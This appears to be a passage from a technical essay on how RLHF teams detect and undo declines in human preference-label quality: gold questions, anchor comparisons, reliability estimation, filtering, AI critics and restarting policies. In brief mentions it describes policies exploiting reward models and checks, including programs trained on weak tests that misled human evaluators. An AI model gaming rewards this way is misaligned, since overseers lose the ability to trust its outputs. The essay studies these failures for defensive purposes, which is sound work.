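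Here $\theta$ measures how much annotators like each policy's summaries apart from their length, and $\gamma$ is the weight of length. The original fit used the whole dataset, but a team could refit the model for every batch and track $\gamma$. When two policies are equally good and one summary is twice as long as the other, annotators choose the longer one 59% of the time if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 67% of the time if it is 1. By a rough calculation, 2,000 ordinary labels per batch would reveal a rise in $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1 if the log of the length ratio had a standard deviation of 0.4.

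Even without a shortcut, $\gamma$ can rise because the policy's longer answers have become more complete, so experts would still need to read some pairs in which the longer answer won. The same method works for headings, lists or an apologetic tone, but only if someone thinks to measure them.

Reward models can help when nobody knows what to measure. The team fits one model to old labels and another to new ones, scores the same pairs with both, and gives experts the pairs on which the models disagree. Any two reward models disagree on some pairs, so the team also needs to measure how often two models disagree when each is fitted to a random half of the old labels. Even if the old and new models disagree more often than that, the reason may be that the old model is unreliable on the new policy's answers.

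### Repeated items and separate cohorts

Annotators contradict themselves fairly often even when nothing is wrong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. People with fixed preferences who chose against them 20% of the time would be about this consistent. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, and the researchers excluded them from later tests.

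*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 inconsistencies in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1, on separate occasions, to a reply that only repeated the prompt, and the higher score suggests careless reading. But the study attributes 14 of the 44 cases to preferences that people form while answering, which can change between occasions even when people read carefully. A low rate of agreement between an annotator's repeated ratings is therefore weaker evidence of declining quality than a drop in that rate over time.

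A few dozen repeats may also miss a real change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock rhetorical pattern in research papers, two annotators marked which items they found annoying. One annotator's share of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Among 80 hidden repeats, this annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which could easily be chance. The items came in random order, so the overall rate was a better signal than the repeats.

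Repeated comparisons also can't detect a consistent shortcut. An annotator who judges responses by their number of headings will make the same choice each time, so annotators' agreement with their own earlier choices would rise as the shortcut spread.

Splitting results by hiring date can reveal a decline that the average hides. Suppose experienced annotators improve from 78% to 82% accuracy while newcomers, who now supply 40% of the labels, are right only 72% of the time. The average stays at 78%. Written reasons are also useful because a poor reason can expose a shortcut behind a correct choice, although an annotator can ask a chatbot to write them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how the Community Alignment dataset team checked both individuals and groups of 500 annotators from one country and language. During the main collection, the team asked for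 a written reason for 28% of choices. Over the whole program, it removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks, and it also removed people for pasted reasons and suspected AI use.

Huang and colleagues offer another way to compare annotators. Their method separately estimates how often each annotator marks a tie when a real preference exists and how often they pick the wrong response. It needs several people's votes on each item, and because it treats an annotator's reliability as fixed, a team would have to refit it for each period to track changes.

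### Anchor comparisons

Anchor comparisons keep the sources of the answers fixed, so a change in the results suggests that the annotators have changed. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their supervised baseline with the human-written ones, and the results stayed roughly steady.

The human summaries never changed, but the team replaced the baseline they were compared with. The training data contain 5,404 comparisons of human summaries with the first version of the baseline, 12,779 with the second, 438 with the third and 1,335 with the fourth. Each replacement restarts the measurement, because annotators may like the new version more. If half of each set came from an earlier period and half from a later one, the comparisons with the second version could reveal a shift as small as about 2.5 percentage points, but those with the fourth could reveal only a shift of about 8 points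 or more. The check was therefore weaker late in the project, when annotators were seeing far more summaries from trained policies.

Anchors also miss drift toward a feature that neither source has, such as headings. A team can avoid this by adding some of each new policy's answers to the anchors.

The largest test of this kind was unplanned. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, using only votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters don't know which models they are judging, and can prefer either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad.

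Of these votes, 17% were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among people who kept voting for a month or more, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of the increase. In 2024, however, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model just as often at the end of the period as at the start. Careless voting would have pushed that rate toward one half. The researchers concluded that people had become harder to satisfy, but that their preferences between answers had held steady.

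This is mildly reassuring for preference labels, which record choices between answers, but less so for labels that depend on a threshold, such as "acceptable" or "significantly better". The evidence on choices is also weaker for 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by several points in the early months, based on few votes. Arena's voters are volunteers who write their own prompts, so even a fixed pair of models kept answering new questions. Chen and colleagues point out that saved prompts and answers would make a stricter anchor.

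### Why gold questions stop working

A gold question works only as long as annotators treat it like any other item. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, Scale made its gold questions from the original GPT-2's output. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, these were indistinguishable from real work at first but became distinguishable as training changed the policy. On the summarization tasks, a set of four loosely worded summaries would have stood out among sets of copied sentences. An annotator could have read the gold questions carefully and skimmed the rest, though nobody reported this.

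Annotators who noticed nothing could also have passed the gold questions. The original GPT-2 seldom copied whole sentences, so the questions rarely included a copied summary for annotators to choose. Scale also kept only items that several trusted annotators agreed on, which tend to be easier. A team can write new gold questions from each policy's answers, but people tend to agree least on the newest answers.

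*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* requires a gold question to have a near-certain answer and to look like the other items. To find such questions, the researchers took the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident 10%. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious tests such as "Please select the first option."

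This method can miss an error that annotators share with the reward model. A reward model that has learned to score headings highly will be most confident about pairs in which the better answer also has more headings. Annotators who count headings would then do well on the test. The researchers suggest having experts filter the questions, which would help if the experts looked for this problem.

Gold questions also tolerate a fair amount of guessing. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator who judges a fraction $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. On questions with a certain answer, this annotator is right with probability

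$$\eta + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

so someone who guesses on 40% of comparisons still gets 80% right. Chance makes small tests more lenient. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, an annotator whose accuracy on gold questions has fallen from 90% to 75% still passes 41% of the time. When one item in twenty is a gold question, those 20 questions take 400 items, which is 33 hours of work at five minutes each.

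Adding gold questions helps less than a statistician might expect, because annotators can adjust their effort to the test. If the test is long and precise, they can safely do just enough to pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proves that when annotators adjust in this way, the uncertainty in the result shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions, instead of exponentially. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the uncertainty by slightly more than half.

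Spot checks can also miss a temporary lapse. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 crowdworkers who each labeled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered, yet passed eight of the ten checks. The researchers chose this worker as an example of drift, so the case shows only that such lapses occur.

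### One curve with three explanations

As Llama 2 improved, annotators rated a sharply growing share of comparisons "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta attributed this to the better models, but careless annotators would have produced the same trend. The last of the 14 weekly batches was also 45 times the size of the first, so many of its annotators were probably new. The Arena results suggest that annotators may also have come to expect a bigger difference before calling one answer clearly better.

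A hypothetical example shows how to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the share of near-ties rises from 20% to 40%, and the team has saved some pairs from the first batch in which one answer is known to be better. Careful annotators chose that answer 80% of the time. The team now mixes these pairs into the latest batch.

| Explanation | Near-ties, new pairs | Near-ties, old pairs | Better answer chosen, old pairs |
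|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's answers are closer in quality | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Annotators mark a quarter of pairs "unsure" without reading them | 40% | 40% | 72.5% |
| Annotators want a bigger difference before stating a clear preference | 40% | 40% | 80% |

It would take about 80 old pairs in each period to distinguish a 20% share of near-ties from a 40% share, and about 500 to distinguish 80% from 72.5% in the last column. Several explanations can be true at once, and the figures would then fall in between.

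Meta's published curve fits all three explanations, but two cheaper checks would add evidence. The team could look at how long annotators spend on "unsure" pairs of similar length. Annotators who have stopped reading get faster, while those weighing two good answers probably take at least as long as before. Experts could also relabel a few hundred of those pairs. If they usually found a clear winner, Meta's explanation would be unlikely.

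### How many labels does it take to see a decline?

Suppose the agreement rate between annotators falls from 75% to 72%. If their errors are independent, each annotator's accuracy has dropped from about 85% to 83%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of double-judged items it needs in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

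With $p_1 = 0.75$ and $p_2 = 0.72$, this comes to about 3,400. If the team sends 5% of its comparisons to a second annotator, it needs about 68,000 comparisons before the fall and as many after it. The whole 2020 summarization dataset had fewer than 65,000. Meta's weekly batches were much larger, but none passed 68,000 until the seventh week.

Larger falls are much easier to detect, because the number of items needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A fall from 75% to 65% takes about 330 double-judged items, or 6,500 comparisons, in each period. A team can also buy more duplicates. In the 2019 experiment, five annotators answered 5% of the queries. Five answers per duplicated item would reduce the 68,000 comparisons to about 20,000, if all items are equally hard. In the 2020 project, 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool.

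These figures are optimistic because they assume that items vary independently. In the Arena study by Chen and colleagues, the standard error of the main result was 0.18 points when they allowed for events affecting a whole week's votes, such as a change to the site, and 0.07 when they didn't. If a whole week's labels can shift together, collecting more labels in the same week doesn't help much, so the team has to wait for more weeks of data.

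Checking more often also produces more false alarms. A team that tests each of 14 weekly batches with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. It can require stronger evidence each week, but then it takes longer to detect real declines. Agreement between annotators may also rise while quality falls, because annotators who adopt the same shortcut agree more often.

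### From the label to the complaint

Even a large error takes time to show. Suppose annotators start favoring answers with more headings in the first week of a contract, and the vendor delivers their labels at the end of that week. The team refits the reward model in week two, trains a policy in week three and sends the policy's answers out for labeling in week four. Somebody could now notice the extra headings, but the people who see the most answers are the annotators who favored them. If the policy reaches the public two months later, the first complaints arrive around week twelve, after almost three months of similar labels.

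These intervals are invented, and a team that retrains every week would move faster. But Lambert describes a similar pace for commercial contracts, in which teams hope the data will improve the model by the fourth or fifth week of six. A month without improvement therefore looks normal, and by the time it looks suspicious, there may be only a week or two of deliveries left. Lambert adds that a team that can't easily feed new data into its training pipeline takes a long time to produce the information a vendor wants to improve its work.

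Old data delays the signal further. Suppose a team trains on all its labels, and the annotators in its first nine equal batches don't care about headings. In the tenth batch, annotators choose the answer with more headings 70% of the time when two answers are equally good. Over all ten batches, the preference is only 52%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would raise the share of answers with many headings from 10% to 20%, which the team might take for a harmless change of style. After four more batches like the tenth, the preference is 57% and the share is 66%. The problem is now obvious, but five of the fourteen batches contain it.

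User complaints aren't clear evidence either. The Arena results suggest that people will complain about a model that hasn't changed, because better models have raised their standards. A team that hears its model has become worse must first check whether it has, and then find out whether labels, code or something else caused the decline.

### What do teams and vendors have reason to check?

Published papers document some organizational causes of delay. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought only one label per comparison, which leaves fewer duplicates for measuring agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* notes that customers don't see how many labels a vendor uses for quality control or throws away. A customer who sees only the accepted labels can't tell whether the vendor rejected 2% of the work or 30%, or whether that share is growing.

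*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* says that monitoring relies on an honor code or on cumbersome checks by experts, and that engineering teams usually treat the labels they receive as the gold standard. The paper offers no survey to support this description of the industry. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what their contracts promised until customers threatened legal or financial action, but he doesn't say how many cases there were.

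A vendor paid for each label it delivers would have a reason not to check labels too closely, because it loses the fee for every label it rejects but has already paid the wages. For example, if wages take 60% of the fee and there are no other costs, rejecting one label in ten cuts the vendor's profit by a quarter. Paying annotators by the hour wouldn't remove this incentive. This is an inference, and no source here shows a vendor ignoring a decline for this reason.

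Vendors also have reason to check their data, since a customer who finds bad data may not come back. In 2019, the labels Scale used to test its freelancers could easily outnumber the ones OpenAI used on short training runs.

Staff at the AI developer may have similar reasons not to look for a decline. A team with a release date and a signed contract gains little in the short term from learning that last month's labels are poor, particularly if it can't postpone the next delivery. This too is an inference, and testing it would require a developer's internal records of when staff first suspected a problem and when they stopped using the labels.

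## What stops the decline from feeding itself?

Once a check reveals a decline, a team can break the loop by cleaning up the labels before a reward model learns from them, helping annotators judge better, getting the reward from another source, or undoing the training that used the bad labels. Most of these remedies work well against random label errors, but errors that annotators share are harder to remove.

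### More votes on each pair

The simplest remedy is to have several people judge the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, although a majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers by five points. A rough calculation supports their choice to use one.

If each annotator is right 83% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. The information a label carries is proportional to $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is its accuracy. Three votes on one pair therefore give $0.85^2 = 0.72$ units of information, while single votes on three similar pairs give $3 \times 0.66^2 = 1.31$. Labeling three pairs once each is almost twice as efficient if the reward model can average over similar pairs. Extra votes make more sense for gold questions, final evaluations and rare topics, where there are few similar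 pairs to average over.

Extra votes also help less when people make mistakes on the same items. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, but the actual majorities, from an average of 5.5 votes, were right only 80.6% of the time. The errors evidently clustered on certain sentences, where more votes would have helped little.

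### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. Huang and colleagues instead use the method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which alternates between estimating each annotator's error rates and estimating the better answer in each pair. The second estimate uses the formula

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

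where $\gamma_{it}$ is the probability that the true preference for pair $i$ is $t$, and $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s vote on that pair. $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the estimated share of pairs on which annotator $j$ votes $k$ when the truth is $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of all pairs whose truth is $t$. Suppose one annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% votes for answer A, and two with an accuracy of 60% vote for B. The odds in favor of A are $9 / (1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$ to 1, so the reliable annotator outvotes the other two.

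Huang and colleagues tested their method on 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. A policy trained with DPO on the resulting labels won 38.3% of its comparisons with a 2023 version of GPT-4, as judged by an AI and adjusted for length, against 35.6% for a policy trained on labels from ordinary voting. Some of the gain may come from discarding doubtful pairs. The researchers excluded ties from training, and 29% of pairs counted as ties under the new method, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. The method needs several votes on each pair and many votes from each annotator. Most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

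The method also favors consensus, because the product in the formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose five annotators judge 100 pairs. Four always choose the answer with more headings, which is better in 60 of the pairs, while the fifth checks the facts and is always right. If the method starts from the majority vote, which follows the headings, it estimates the four's accuracy at 100% and the fifth's at 60%.

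A team could start the calculation from the fifth annotator's votes and get the opposite result, but that would require four people to have independently made the same 40 mistakes, which is far less likely under the model than one person making 40 mistakes alone. The wrong labels also count for more in training, because these 40 pairs now score 0.44 in Huang and colleagues' formula for the strength of agreement, while a 4-to-1 vote among equally reliable annotators scores 0.28. Estimating reliability only on pairs that experts have checked would avoid this, but it would take experts' time.

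### When does dropping labels help?

A team can also discard the labels it trusts least, but this didn't help in the 2020 project. Annotators recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated a threshold for each annotator above which labels should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They found that labels below the threshold were less useful than the others but still better to include than to omit. Leaving out annotators who agreed less with the researchers didn't help either.

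The same kind of calculation suggests why. If a team gives $n$ labels equal weight and their errors are random, together they carry information proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2p_i-1)\Big)^2$$

Adding a label to the training data helps if its accuracy exceeds 50% by more than about half the margin of the average label. When average accuracy is 83%, that margin is 33 points, so any label with an accuracy above 66.5% is worth keeping. On the hardest comparisons, the weakest annotators agreed with researchers about 65% of the time, as often as the researchers agreed with each other. If both groups were equally accurate, each was right about 77% of the time, so even those labels were worth keeping.

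Newer filters target labels that are more likely wrong than right. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets, then trained a reward model to ignore a set share of the data, chosen because the labels contradicted those of similar answers. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 31% of the variation in the test labels, up from 9%. The policy improved less, with a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rising from 0.727 to 0.745.

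Filtering also helps with errors already in some datasets. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, varied how much data two of the methods removed and got the best results at 20% to 30%. Earlier work had estimated a similar proportion of errors in HH-RLHF.

The most useful comparison comes from *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft that trained one reward model on HH-RLHF and another on OpenAI's summarization labels. The study then reversed the labels that each model contradicted, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summarization data. Reversing them raised the trained policy's win rate against a supervised baseline from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. An AI judge decided these comparisons too. The summarization data, which Stiennon's team had failed to improve by filtering, also gained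 little from this method, probably because its labels were better to begin with.

However, some gains from filtering come from removing correctly labeled examples that are too difficult for the model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) finds that such examples can harm DPO training, and that larger models can learn from more of them. A filter that helps a small model might therefore discard good labels that a larger one could learn from.

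None of these filters is a good defense against shared errors. In the five-annotator example, the fifth annotator's correct labels are the ones that contradict their neighbors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors are as systematic as correct labels. A team that filtered each new batch with the previous round's reward model could throw away the labels that would have corrected that model.

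Changing the reward model's structure has had some success against one shared bias. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* builds each reward from a small number of positive factors and pushes the weights of the rest toward zero. This reward model beat a standard one with up to 40% of the training labels flipped. On a test in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, it also reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12, although the researchers hadn't specified length as a bias to remove. But the labels alone don't show whether annotators had a good reason to like a feature, so a strong enough shortcut could survive as one of the main factors.

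### Helping annotators see the flaw

When annotators can't see that an answer is wrong, a team can show them a model's critique of it. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The contractors then compared critiques of that code, partly by whether they mentioned the inserted bug. The known bugs gave the critic's training a reference point that didn't depend on how convincing a critique sounded.

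CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the ChatGPT training pool, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". Adding votes or a filter would not reliably have caught errors that annotators generally missed.

But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they may have been checking its comments more than looking for bugs it had missed.

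Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help lead people to defer to an AI, using 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. Unaided crowdworkers were right on 71% of the sentences the AI judged correctly and 62% of those it got wrong. When crowdworkers saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict, their accuracy rose to 79% on the sentences the AI judged correctly and stayed about the same, at 64%, on the others. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they were right on up to 86% of the sentences it judged correctly but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it got wrong, so the help brought no significant gain overall.

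This result changed in a later round, when the same pool of crowdworkers had become better at the task with practice. The evidence no longer helped them, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. A team may therefore need to withdraw a tool designed for new annotators as those annotators improve.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern on the questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident about. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) draws on both studies and points out that people defer too much on the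 items where their judgment is most needed.

In an RLHF project, such deference turns one model's mistake into an error shared across annotators' labels. Asking annotators to decide before they see any AI advice can reduce this deference, according to earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues. It also gives the team an unassisted label for comparison. But the protection is incomplete. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people answered before seeing the network's answer on every trial, and their initial answers still drifted toward its bias.

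### Sending people only the hard cases

Another option is to let an AI label most pairs and have people label only the ones it probably gets wrong. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people's majority votes were used for the 280 low-confidence sentences (15% of the total), and to 91.3% when those people were also given the evidence.

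Using an AI's confidence to decide which items people should judge depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and combining its judgments with people's raised accuracy only from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even choosing the better judgment every time would have reached only about 78%.

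*RLTHF* uses a reward model to find likely mistakes. A language model labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The team then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support their labels. It keeps the labels at the top, reverses those at the very bottom and sends the next-lowest pairs to people for labeling. Each human label counts four times in training the next reward model, and the process repeats. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, or about 9,700 pairs, label accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%.

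No new annotators took part. The "human" labels came from the datasets, in which the researchers had already reversed every label that a reward model contradicted. They did this because human errors tend to fall among the hard pairs the method selects, and those errors could spread through later rounds. A real project would have to deal with them, so its savings would probably be smaller.

The method can also miss a consistent bias in the AI's labels. If the AI always prefers answers with lists, the reward model learns that preference and agrees strongly with the labels. Those pairs then end up at the top, where people check fewer than one in a thousand.

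### AI feedback has a loop of its own

The researchers also ran the process without any human labels, starting from labels generated by GPT-4o mini. The table shows the reward model's accuracy after each round.

| Round | HH-RLHF, AI labels only | HH-RLHF, some human labels | Summaries, AI labels only | Summaries, some human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
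| 3 | 73.5% | 84.7% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 75.2% | 83.7% |

With only AI labels, each reward model learned from labels that the previous one had helped select, so the process had no outside source of correction. Accuracy stalled but didn't decline. The policy wasn't part of this loop because the answers never changed.

Training a policy over several rounds with an AI judge can reproduce the larger loop. In the toy model, a judge that prefers flawed answers in 60% of mixed pairs spreads the flaw equally fast whether it is a person or a language model. But a frozen AI judge doesn't tire or get used to the policy's style, so its preference stays at 60%.

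That advantage can disappear if the team builds each new judge from its latest policy. Language models tend to favor their own outputs, which is why Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude as the judge in their final evaluation. A judge built from a policy that has picked up the flaw may favor the flaw more strongly, as annotators do in the toy model's "exposure" case. A majority vote over repeated judgments from the same judge removes only its random errors.

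But AI labels are much easier to repair. If a team discovers that its AI judge favors responses with headings, it can change the judge and relabel every old pair for the price of the computation. Relabeling 100,000 pairs by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 8,000 hours.

For some tasks, a team can replace judgments with automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that such checks were the most resistant to exploitation by the policy, followed by AI judges that could see a correct answer, and then by judges that had only a supervised model's best answers for comparison. They also got better results by training on mathematics and code early.

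An automatic check stays the same as the policy changes, so the policy can't degrade it. But the check can be incomplete from the start. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only two simple tests, the resulting programs misled human evaluators. Automatic checks also can't judge qualities such as kindness of tone.

### Holding a batch back, and undoing it

A team can keep each new batch out of training until experts have relabeled a sample of it. If annotators start judging responses by how many headings they have in the first week of a contract, an audit in the second week could catch it before any reward model has learned the shortcut. The experts still have to recognize the problem, and detecting a small decline takes hundreds of relabeled pairs.

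The audit also takes time, though annotators can keep working during it. If a team retrains every week and each audit takes a week, the team trains on labels for answers from a model one version older than it would without the audit. Anthropic's experience suggests that fresh labels are valuable.

To find a bad batch that has gotten through, a team needs a record of who made each label and when, under which instructions, on which policies' answers, and with what AI assistance. Many public datasets don't even include who made each label. HelpSteer2, the second dataset that Huang and colleagues used, has no annotator identities, so they had to treat each vote's position in the record as if it were a person.

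Deleting bad labels corrects the data much faster than diluting them with new ones. In the earlier example, five of fourteen batches favored headings and raised the overall preference for headings to 57%. Deleting those five brings it back to 50%. If the team keeps them, it needs 36 more neutral batches to bring the preference down to 52%.

Deleting a batch of labels doesn't remove all of its influence, because earlier labels affect which answers annotators see later. Stiennon and colleagues published where the summaries used to train each reward model came from, so readers can trace this influence. They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and their third on about 47,000. About 6,800 of the 47,000 included a summary that the first reward model had selected or that came from a policy trained with it.

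Even if the first batch had been bad, those 6,800 later labels could still have been good. When a careful annotator rejects a bad summary, that label helps train the next reward model to score similar summaries lower, whatever produced the summary. A team should therefore delete the faulty labels but keep sound labels on answers from models trained with them.

The team may also need to reset the policy. Suppose the flaw in the toy model has reached 86% of answers, and retrained annotators prefer the flawed answer in only 40% of mixed pairs. If the team trains only on new labels but continues from its current policy, the share of flawed answers falls to 74%, 56%, 36% and 20% over four rounds, so the repair takes as long as the damage did. If the team restarts from the original policy, the share is 10% after one round.

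Restarting was also the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. Stiennon and colleagues in effect restarted every time, since all the reinforcement-learning policies they list began from a supervised model rather than from one another. Restarting from a copy saved just before the bad batch would keep more of what the policy had learned from good labels, if the team knows which batch was bad.
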